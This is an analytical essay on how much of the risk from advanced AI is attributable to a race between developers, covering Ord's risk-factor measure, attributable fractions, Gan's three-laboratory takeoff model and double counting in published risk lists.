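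Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with evidence about AI risks in general, which they call an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues also found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. A company can revise a voluntary commitment when a rival gets close, even if the rival is only a pretext.

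## How much of the risk is due to the race

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that rivals can affect their precautions, but this doesn't show how much danger the rivalry adds. Measuring that requires comparing the current risk with what it would be without a race, and "without a race" can mean several things.

### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if people reduced the factor as far as they could. For extinction, this counterfactual contribution is

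P(extinction | factor at its present level) − P(extinction | factor at its achievable minimum).

The achievable minimum might not be zero. If governments could at best slow a race a little, the race's contribution would be only the risk removed by that slowdown.

Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and attributed a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on his book, quotes his conclusion that great-power war contributes more than most of the specific dangers he examined.

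80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates about a one-in-three chance that such a war breaks out in roughly the next 30 years. Ord's 1.7 points therefore average over futures with and without a war. If the chance of war over the century were 50%, and only wars that happened added risk, a war would add about 3.4 points. A race between AI companies is already under way, so its contribution doesn't need to be averaged in this way.

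The level of a risk factor can also change. When Ord wrote his book, a great-power war within the decade seemed almost unthinkable to him, but he later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had increased the danger.

Ord attributes about a tenth of all existential risk to great-power war. He admits that this figure is imprecise, and the reading notes raise the problem of estimating an effect with little or no precedent. The effect of an AI race is hard to estimate for the same reason. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that Ord gives unaligned AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Someone who accepted this estimate and thought that half of the danger would vanish without a race would conclude that the race contributes 5 percentage points, about three times as much as great-power war. But they would need a reason to choose half rather than a tenth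 or nine tenths.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists often express a factor's contribution as a share of the risk:

attributable fraction = (risk with the factor − risk without it) / risk with the factor.

In the earlier example, a race raised the probability of extinction from 5% to 20%, so the attributable fraction is 15/20, or 75%. In the example of 100 futures, 60 had no race and the overall risk was 11%. If the race explained the whole difference in risk between futures with and without one, preventing every race would lower the overall risk to 5%, and the fraction would be 6/11, or about 55%. Epidemiologists call this second figure the population attributable fraction.

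These fractions can add up to more than 100% when two causes strengthen each other. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and people exposed to both are in much more danger than the separate effects would suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lung cancer kills this many people in every 1,000:

| | Don't smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **No asbestos** | 1 | 10 |
| **Asbestos** | 5 | 50 |

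If the people exposed to both had never smoked, deaths among them would have fallen from 50 to 5, so 90% of the deaths are attributable to smoking. If they had avoided asbestos instead, deaths would have fallen from 50 to 10, so 80% are attributable to asbestos. The fractions add up to 170% because 36 of the 50 deaths required both causes, so avoiding either one would have prevented them.

The risk could depend on both the race and the difficulty of controlling AI. If AI were easy to control, hurried laboratories would do little harm, and if laboratories had plenty of time, they might learn to control even a difficult system. Two people could then both be right if one attributed 90% of the risk to the race and the other attributed 90% to the difficulty of control.

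The fractions can also add up to less than 100%. If two laboratories are each about to release an AI that would kill everyone, stopping only one saves nobody, so each laboratory's fraction is zero.

### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, separates two reasons why rivals go too fast. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. At full speed, they put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control.

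Each month that an AI system is in use adds some danger, and so does each step to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level.

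A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A laboratory that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

Suppose a laboratory arrives a month later. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because it values later income less, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It would accept the delay only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe rose by about 2.75% in relative terms. But when one laboratory delays alone, takeoff becomes safer by only a third as much as when all three delay. So no laboratory will slow down by itself unless a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.25%.

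An agreement that binds all three laboratories needs a gain of only 0.25%, because no laboratory's odds change when they all arrive a month later. Gan calculates that the laboratories would then cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%. Takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

The gap between 75% and 6% has two causes. One is the contest, since being early helps to win the prize. The other is that each laboratory ignores its rivals' losses in a catastrophe, which are two thirds of the industry's total. Gan removes each cause separately and gets these probabilities of catastrophe:

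| | Each counts only its own loss | Each counts the losses of all three |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed helps to win the prize** | 75% | 33% |
| **A lottery awards the prize** | 12% | 6% |

Removing the contest lowers the probability by 63 points, or 91% of the 69-point gap. Making laboratories count each other's losses lowers it by 42 points, or 61% of the gap. These shares add up to 152% because the two causes interact, much as smoking and asbestos do. A laboratory that counts only a third of the loss needs three times as much added safety to justify any sacrifice, including worse odds of winning the prize.

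### Dividing the risk with a Shapley value

The share of the gap due to each factor depends on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, it accounts for 91% of the gap and the neglect of rivals' losses for 9%. If the neglect is removed first, the contest accounts for 39% and the neglect for 61%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% and the neglect for 35%.

Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. With three causes, the average would be over six orders. For people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the method attributes 27 of the 50 deaths to smoking, 22 to asbestos, and one to neither, because it would have happened anyway.

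The method divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't predict what any policy would achieve. In Gan's model, 65% of the gap is about 45 points, but a government that turned the prize into a lottery would remove 63 points if it did nothing else, or 27 if it had already made the laboratories pay for the harm they might do each other.

The share of the risk due to the race also depends on what "race" means. Strictly, it means only the contest to arrive first. Even if arriving first brought no advantage, companies that ignored each other's losses would go too fast, just as factories pollute a river without racing each other. But people who blame "the race" often mean that nobody coordinates the laboratories, and in that sense the race accounts for the whole gap.

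### What the alternative to a race would be

The race's contribution depends even more on what would replace it. Gan's results allow several comparisons with three laboratories racing at full speed:

| Alternative | Probability of catastrophe | Risk removed | Share of the original 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory slows to the agreed pace by itself | 57% | 18 points | 24% |
| Two laboratories race instead of three | 53% | 22 points | 29% |
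| A head start improves the odds half as much | 49% | 26 points | 35% |
| An agreement delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% | 28 points | 37% |
| An agreement sets no limit on the delay | 6% | 69 points | 92% |

If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, a laboratory with no rivals would choose the same pace as three with an unlimited agreement, because it would have nobody to beat and nobody else's losses to ignore.

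The race accounts for between 24% and 92% of the same risk, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Ord's formula requires an alternative that people could achieve, so the last row is doubtful. Laboratories would have to keep nearly all their computing power away from capability research for almost six years, even though each could improve its odds by cheating. A one-year delay is easier to imagine, and compared with that, the race accounts for a little over a third of the risk.

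Publishing all capability findings immediately would also end the contest. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all three. Gan shows that the laboratories would then have reason to slow to the pace they would choose under an agreement, even without one. This is surprising because people usually worry that publishing such research will speed up a race. The result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. A laboratory that published late would keep a head start, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would receive the findings too.

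### Scenario numbers

As Gan says, none of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much laboratories would have to care about the prize to race that fast despite so much danger, but not whether real laboratories care that much.

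If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, an agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 4%, and the race adds 21 points instead of 69. The contest's share of that increase is also smaller, at 69% if counted first, 20% if counted second and 44% on average. When AI is less dangerous, each month of waiting adds less safety, so laboratories that ignore each other's losses hurry even without a prize. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for each other's losses are enough to make them put more than half of their computing power into capability research, so the model produces a race even without a contest.

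Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, while the surveys also allow for slower progress. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be. The claim that the race explains most of the gap is therefore convincing only if a full-speed takeoff would be very dangerous.

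These are also probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. If only one catastrophe in ten killed everyone, the race would add about 7 percentage points to the risk of extinction instead of 69, but its share of that risk would still be 92%. The share would change only if the race also affected whether people survived a catastrophe, for example by making governments too suspicious of each other to fight an escaped AI together.

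### What the extra time buys

An agreement helps so much in this model because safety researchers can make much more progress in 69 months than in 18. At Gan's baseline rate of learning, the extra 51 months make AI of any given capability about 80 times less dangerous by the end of takeoff.

AI is still fairly weak for most of that time. According to the paper's formulas, about 64 of the 69 months pass before AI is halfway through the takeoff period in capability. The model assumes that researchers learn as quickly from weak systems as from strong ones, and that everything they learn applies to the strong ones. If the most important problems appear only in the second half, an agreement of this kind would leave about five months to study them. That is more than the three months available at full speed, but hardly enough to make AI 80 times safer.

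In the extreme case where safety research yields nothing, slowing down only prolongs the exposure to danger, so laboratories would not choose to slow down whether they were racing or had an agreement. The race would therefore add nothing to the risk, however fiercely they competed.

If safety research is twice as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe is 44% with a race and 3.5% with an agreement, so the race adds about 40 percentage points. The probability with a race would be only 32% if the laboratories kept to their original pace, but they respond to the smaller danger by racing faster and putting 95% of their computing power into capability research.

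Forcing each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, has a similar effect. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54% as the laboratories speed up. Combining the same rule with an agreement on pace lowers it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to reduce the danger without slowing the race, since it asks companies for audits and internal controls but sets no limit on pace.

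Waiting also carries risk, since people remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore considers how AI relates to other existential risks, as well as how quickly safety research would help. Ord's figures suggest that the risk from waiting is small. His one in six is about 17%, of which unaligned AI accounts for 10 points, leaving about 7 points a century for everything else. If that risk is spread evenly, 51 months of exposure adds 0.3 points. This matters little if a race adds 69 points, but it could outweigh the benefit of waiting if safety research hardly helps.

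### If safety is easy or impossible

Suppose researchers need some unknown amount of time to learn how to control advanced AI, and anyone who builds it sooner loses control. A race leaves them 18 months and an agreement leaves them 69. With invented probabilities, three people might see the problem like this:

| Time needed | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 18 months | 90% | 20% | 1% |
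| 18 to 69 months | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Longer, or nobody ever succeeds | 2% | 30% | 95% |
| **Risk with a race** | 10% | 80% | 99% |
| **Risk with an agreement** | 2% | 30% | 95% |
| **Added by the race** | 8 points | 50 points | 4 points |

The race makes a difference only if researchers need between 18 and 69 months to solve the problem. If they need less time, they solve it even during a race, and if they need more, an agreement doesn't give them enough. People who are unsure how hard the problem is therefore have the most reason to want an agreement, because optimists and pessimists both think it would probably change nothing.

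The optimist and the pessimist still disagree about how much of the risk is due to the race. The optimist attributes 8 of 10 percentage points to it, or 80% of the risk, while the pessimist attributes 4 of 99, or about 4%. Calling the race "the main cause" of the danger can therefore be optimistic, because it implies that people could solve the technical problem if they took their time.

The race accounts for more of the risk if, without one, people could decide not to build advanced AI at all. The pessimist reaches 95% by assuming that the laboratories go ahead after 69 months whether or not they have learned to control it. If they stopped instead, nobody would lose control, and the pessimist would attribute all 99 points to the race. On this view, a race adds risk by preventing a halt, and it adds the most when advanced AI cannot be made safe.

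But ending the race would not guarantee a halt. Developers would have to recognise that their methods were inadequate before they built the dangerous system, and then give up the profits until they solved the problem. If they did this in only half of the cases where 69 months was too short, the pessimist's risk without a race would be about 48%, and the race would add about 51 percentage points. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor is close is some evidence that a developer might stop, but no company has had to delay for decades to keep such a promise.

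Gan's model doesn't allow a permanent halt. Each laboratory always does some capability research and computing power keeps growing, so advanced AI eventually arrives. Even with an agreement, the laboratories accept a 6% probability of catastrophe because, in their view, the losses from further delay would outweigh the added safety.

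## How double counting distorts comparisons between pathways

If a race leads to extinction, it does so through something like a war or an uncontrolled AI. A list of extinction risks probably includes those causes already, so adding a separate estimate for the risk from a race would count the same extinctions twice. This mistake is easy to make because the estimates are all probabilities of extinction and look much alike.

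### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an AI race.

| | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8% | 3% | 7.0% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| War | 2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Total | 12% | 4% | 10.4% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average, which for loss of control is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 3% = 7.0%. Every extinction is counted in exactly one row, so the rows add up to the total.

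If the race explains the whole difference between the first two columns, preventing it would lower the total from 10.4% to 4%, so the race contributes 6.4 percentage points. If someone then adds a fourth row for the AI race at 6.4%, the total rises to 16.8% and loss of control falls from 67% of the total to 42%, although the actual risk has not changed. A donor comparing AI with another danger that has a 12% probability would then wrongly conclude that AI was the bigger threat.

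The 6.4 points consist of 4.0 from loss of control, 0.8 from pathogens and 1.6 from war, and the first three rows already include all of them. There are two ways to count them only once:

| | By direct cause | By factor | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Engineered pathogen | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| War | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| AI race | no row | 6.4% | 6.4% |
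| Total | 10.4% | 10.4% | 16.8% |

In the list by factor, the first three rows contain only the risk that would remain if nobody raced. The first two lists are both correct, but the first shows what would kill people, while the second shows how much risk a race adds.

A correct total doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. Suppose a researcher moves the race's share of loss of control into a separate row but leaves its share of the other pathways in their own rows. The rows are then 3.0% for loss of control, 1.8% for pathogens, 1.6% for war and 4.0% for the race. They still add up to 10.4%, so nothing is counted twice. But loss of control now looks less than twice as likely as war, even though it is more than four times as likely when the risks are grouped by direct cause.

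### Extinctions during a race and because of one

In 1,000 futures with the same probabilities, 800 would have a race, and 96 of those would end in extinction. Another 8 extinctions would happen in the 200 futures without a race. So 96 of the 104 extinctions, or 92%, would happen during a race.

If nobody had raced in those 800 futures, 32 of them (4%) would still have ended in extinction. Only 64 of the 104 extinctions are therefore due to the race, so its attributable fraction is 62%.

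The 92% would be high even if racing were harmless, so it doesn't measure how much racing is to blame. If the probability of extinction were 4% with or without a race, 80% of extinctions would still happen during a race, because 80% of the futures contain one.

### Estimates that already include the race

A researcher who studies today's laboratories and estimates an 8% chance of losing control has probably included the race already, because those laboratories are racing. If the researcher then reads that racing adds 5 percentage points and raises the estimate to 13%, the race counts twice within a single row, which is harder to notice than an extra row. If the estimate for pathogens stays at 2%, this double counting makes loss of control appear six and a half times as likely as a pathogen, rather than four times.

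To find out whether an estimate includes the race, one can ask the person who made it what it would be if the race ended tomorrow. If the 8% estimate would fall to 3%, it already included the race. But someone who based an estimate purely on technical arguments about how hard AI is to control may have imagined a developer with plenty of time, and in that case it is right to add some risk for racing.

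News about a race can lead to the same mistake. In an update to his estimates, Ord distinguishes between actions that change a risk and evidence that changes what people know about it. For climate change, cutting emissions lowered the risk. Evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than people had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. In the worked example, learning that a race is definitely under way should raise the total only from 10.4% to 12%, because the earlier estimate already assumed that a race was likely. A treaty that ended the race would lower the total to 4%.

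People can also count protective effects twice. Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk this century assumes that people will recognise the danger and take significant steps to reduce it. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. Anyone who lowers his figure because governments might agree to slow down is probably counting some of those efforts twice.

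### Pathways with a common cause

Another error is to treat pathways as independent when a race makes all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and each of two pathways to extinction has a probability of 80% if there is a race and zero if there isn't. Each pathway then has an overall probability of 40%.

If the two pathways were independent, the chance of escaping both would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the probability of extinction would be 64%. But everyone survives if there is no race. If there is one, the chance of escaping both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, assuming nothing else connects the pathways. Since the chance of a race is 50%, the probability of extinction is half of 96%, or 48%.

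The total is lower than 64% because the two dangers tend to occur in the same futures, and humanity can go extinct only once. Assuming independence also makes work on a single pathway look more useful than it is. Blocking either pathway leaves a 40% probability of extinction. That would be a reduction of 24 percentage points if the pathways were independent, but the true reduction is only 8 points, from 48%, because in most futures with a race the other pathway would kill everyone anyway. Preventing the race would lower the probability of extinction from 48% to zero.

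These effects shrink quickly as the probabilities fall. Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* that the odd effects of combining risks matter very little when all the risks are close to zero. If each pathway had a probability of 4% with a race instead of 80%, assuming independence would give a total of 3.96%, and the correct figure would be 3.92%. The error therefore matters mainly to people who think extinction is quite likely.

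Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing partly because there are "multiple credible independent catastrophic risks from AI". They mean that aligning AI would not remove the other dangers, which is true even if a race makes all of them more likely. They don't multiply any probabilities, but a reader who took "independent" in its statistical sense might overestimate the total risk. The argument against racing would still hold after correcting for this, because if racing contributes to several risks, ending the race would reduce them all at once.

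### Leaving the race out

A list of extinction risks organized by direct cause correctly leaves out the race between AI developers, but a reader using it to decide what to work on might conclude that the race doesn't matter.

The distortion is worse if the estimates also leave out the race. Suppose three specialists each estimate the risk from their own pathway. Each treats competition between laboratories as somebody else's subject and assumes that developers take their time. They estimate 3% for loss of control, 1% for pathogens and 0% for war. Their total is 4% instead of 10.4%, and war disappears from the list. People trying to avoid double counting could easily make this mistake by removing the race's contribution from every row without counting it anywhere else.

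### How published lists handle races

Overlap between items in a list of dangers is not a mistake if the list is meant to explain them. It causes errors when someone adds up the items or ranks them as though they were separate.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* divides its subject into four sources of risk: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The paper puts no probabilities on them and describes how they combine, though it calls the division a decomposition, which might suggest that they don't overlap. In one example, three of the four sources contribute to a single catastrophe: a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone uses the system to do harm.

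The race would be hard to assign a probability in this list. The paper's chapter on it covers automated warfare, companies that put profits before safety, and the gradual displacement of humanity by AI. The probability of displacement could reasonably go in the race's row, since it has no other obvious place in the list. But companies that neglect safety would do much of their harm through accidents and rogue AIs, which have their own rows.

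*The AI Risk Spectrum* separates causes from factors more clearly. Its three main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of the economy and politics. Race dynamics belong to a separate group of "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse. The paper gives algorithmic trading as an example of a systemic risk. Traders adopted it for its speed before adequate safeguards existed, which contributed to sudden market crashes. The paper says its categories are "not cleanly separable" and are meant to help explain the subject.

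However, the amplifiers overlap. Besides races, they include corporate indifference, when a company knows its product is dangerous and sells it anyway, and collective action problems, when everyone would benefit from a precaution but nobody takes it. The paper notes that competition can lead to both. Suppose someone estimates that the race, indifference and failed cooperation each make a disaster 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying the three gives a factor of about 3.4. But if indifference and failed cooperation are just the ways the race raises the risk, the correct factor is 1.5.

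In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) finds that how people categorise these risks seems "fairly subjective". Chin instead traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences, noting other sources of risk that contribute along the way. This method would suit a race well, because a race could contribute to several pathways without being one itself. Even so, Chin's six risks include geopolitical risk alongside cyber offence and sudden loss of control. Chin chose the six partly because people often discuss them, and does not claim that they are mutually exclusive.

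### Ord's table

Ord's table in *The Precipice* must be read with more care because it contains both probabilities and a total. For the next hundred years, he puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 and from other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and the natural risks much lower.

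These figures add up to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%, and Ord's own total of one in six is about 17%. The figures are too heavily rounded for these differences to mean much, but the three totals are close enough to suggest that he regards the rows as mostly separate.

Ord's risk table has no row for great-power war, even though he attributes about 1.7 percentage points of risk to it. The omission is consistent because most of those points must already be in the rows for the risks that such a war would increase. Adding 1.7 to his total would count most of them twice.

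The row for unaligned AI is harder to interpret. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Ord concentrates on AI that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. The 1 in 10 might cover all of these, or only the first, with the others either negligible or not estimated. If it covers them all, adding a row for misuse would count some of the risk twice, but if it doesn't, leaving misuse out would make the total too low. The post also mentions AI that destabilises nuclear strategy, which could be counted under either AI or nuclear war.

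It is also unclear how much racing Ord assumed in his 1 in 10 estimate. He assumed some, since he warns that the builders of an AI may be trying to win wars or maximise profits rather than align it with human values. Anyone raising his estimate because laboratories are now competing would need to know how much competition he already expected, and the table doesn't give that.

According to Ord, each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and according to the post, even that range is probably too narrow. This uncertainty is much larger than the effect of the extra row in the worked example, which made the total 1.6 times as large. Double counting still matters because an extra row for a harmful factor always makes the total too high, whereas an honest estimate can be wrong in either direction. People can also correct double counting without learning anything new about AI.

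*Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's reason for comparing risks, which is that they differ so much in size that it is extremely important to work on the right ones. The total risk depends heavily on the largest few, which are among the least understood, so a mistake about what belongs in the AI row can affect the total more than a mistake about all the natural risks together.

### A survey that ranks competition

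Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, rank competition alongside the dangers it feeds. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts first assumed business as usual, meaning that governments and organisations would add no new precautions specific to AI. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so these are not estimates of extinction. Four of the five most severe risks were:

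| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The survey defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition makes the race a risk factor, and many of the catastrophes it leads to would also belong under another heading, such as dangerous capabilities.

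Saeri and colleagues don't claim that their categories are mutually exclusive. The categories come from earlier work that sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups, placing each risk in the most relevant one. This keeps a documented risk from being counted twice, but an expert can still imagine the same catastrophe under two headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

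These figures can't be added together, because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those 18 alone would total at least 180%. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, which displays the results, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, so the percentages for different risks are not shares of one total. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as about 22%, the figure for the largest risk. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these estimates.

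The ranking is more useful than a sum, but it depends on how the experts understood the question. They estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" each risk. For competition, one expert might have counted every catastrophe that happens during a race, while another counted only those that would not happen without one. In the worked example, the first would answer 9.6% and the second 6.4%. In the survey, competitive dynamics and power centralisation are only 1.4 percentage points apart, so a different reading could have reversed their order.

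Forecasters can avoid these problems by estimating the total risk first and then splitting it. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. A forecaster could split that 3% by direct cause or by factor, and either way the parts could not add up to more than 3%.

### What to work on

A row in one of these lists gives the most that anyone could achieve by eliminating the danger completely. To choose what to do, a government or a donor needs to know how much risk a particular measure would remove and what it would cost. In the worked example, several possible measures would have these effects:

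| Measure | Remaining risk | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A completely reliable way to control AI | 3.4% | 7.0 points |
| No race | 4.0% | 6.4 points |
| Rules that make racing laboratories as careful as unhurried ones | 6.4% | 4.0 points |
| Half the chance of a race | 7.2% | 3.2 points |
| Complete protection against pathogens | 8.6% | 1.8 points |

The list by direct cause has no row for the race, yet preventing a race would remove almost as much risk as finding a reliable way to control AI. Halving the chance of a race would remove more risk than eliminating every pathogen. It would also remove more risk for the money than reliable control would, if control cost more than about 2.2 times as much.

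According to Ord, one advantage of his approach is that people can directly compare the percentages for risks and risk factors, as in the table. But the benefits of different measures can overlap, just as smoking and asbestos can both contribute to the same death. Reliable control and the absence of a race would together remove 9.4 points, not the 13.4 obtained by adding their separate reductions, because both would prevent the same 4.0 points of loss of control.

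The rules in the third row would not end the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the drug industry as a model. Drug companies compete intensely but rarely neglect safety to do so, because regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines they know to be safe. AI developers face much less pressure of this kind. In the example, such rules remove less risk than ending the race would, because they do nothing about the wars and pathogens that the race makes more likely. They could still be the best choice if they were much easier to achieve.

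Working on a risk factor can also protect against being wrong about the pathways. If AI was never going to escape human control, research on controlling it would not have reduced the risk of extinction, but preventing the race would still have removed 2.4 points of risk from pathogens and war. This advantage disappears if the race can't be stopped or doesn't affect the other pathways.

Saeri and colleagues also provide limited evidence on whether experts think the risk from competition can be reduced. They asked experts for estimates in a scenario with pragmatic precautions. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities, still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, so experts expected its figure to fall from 16.6% to 10% or less. The figure for dangerous capabilities may have fallen by more and still ended above 10%, so this doesn't show that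 competition is easier to address.

When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord suggests dividing resources in proportion to how much each contributes to the total. In the worked example, dividing 100 researchers by the list of direct causes would put 67 on loss of control and none on the race, while dividing them by the list of factors would put 29 on loss of control and 62 on the race. Both lists are correct, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Using the list that counts the race twice would put 42 on loss of control and 38 on the race. Those numbers result from an arithmetic mistake, not a judgement about what the researchers could achieve, even though they look like a sensible compromise.
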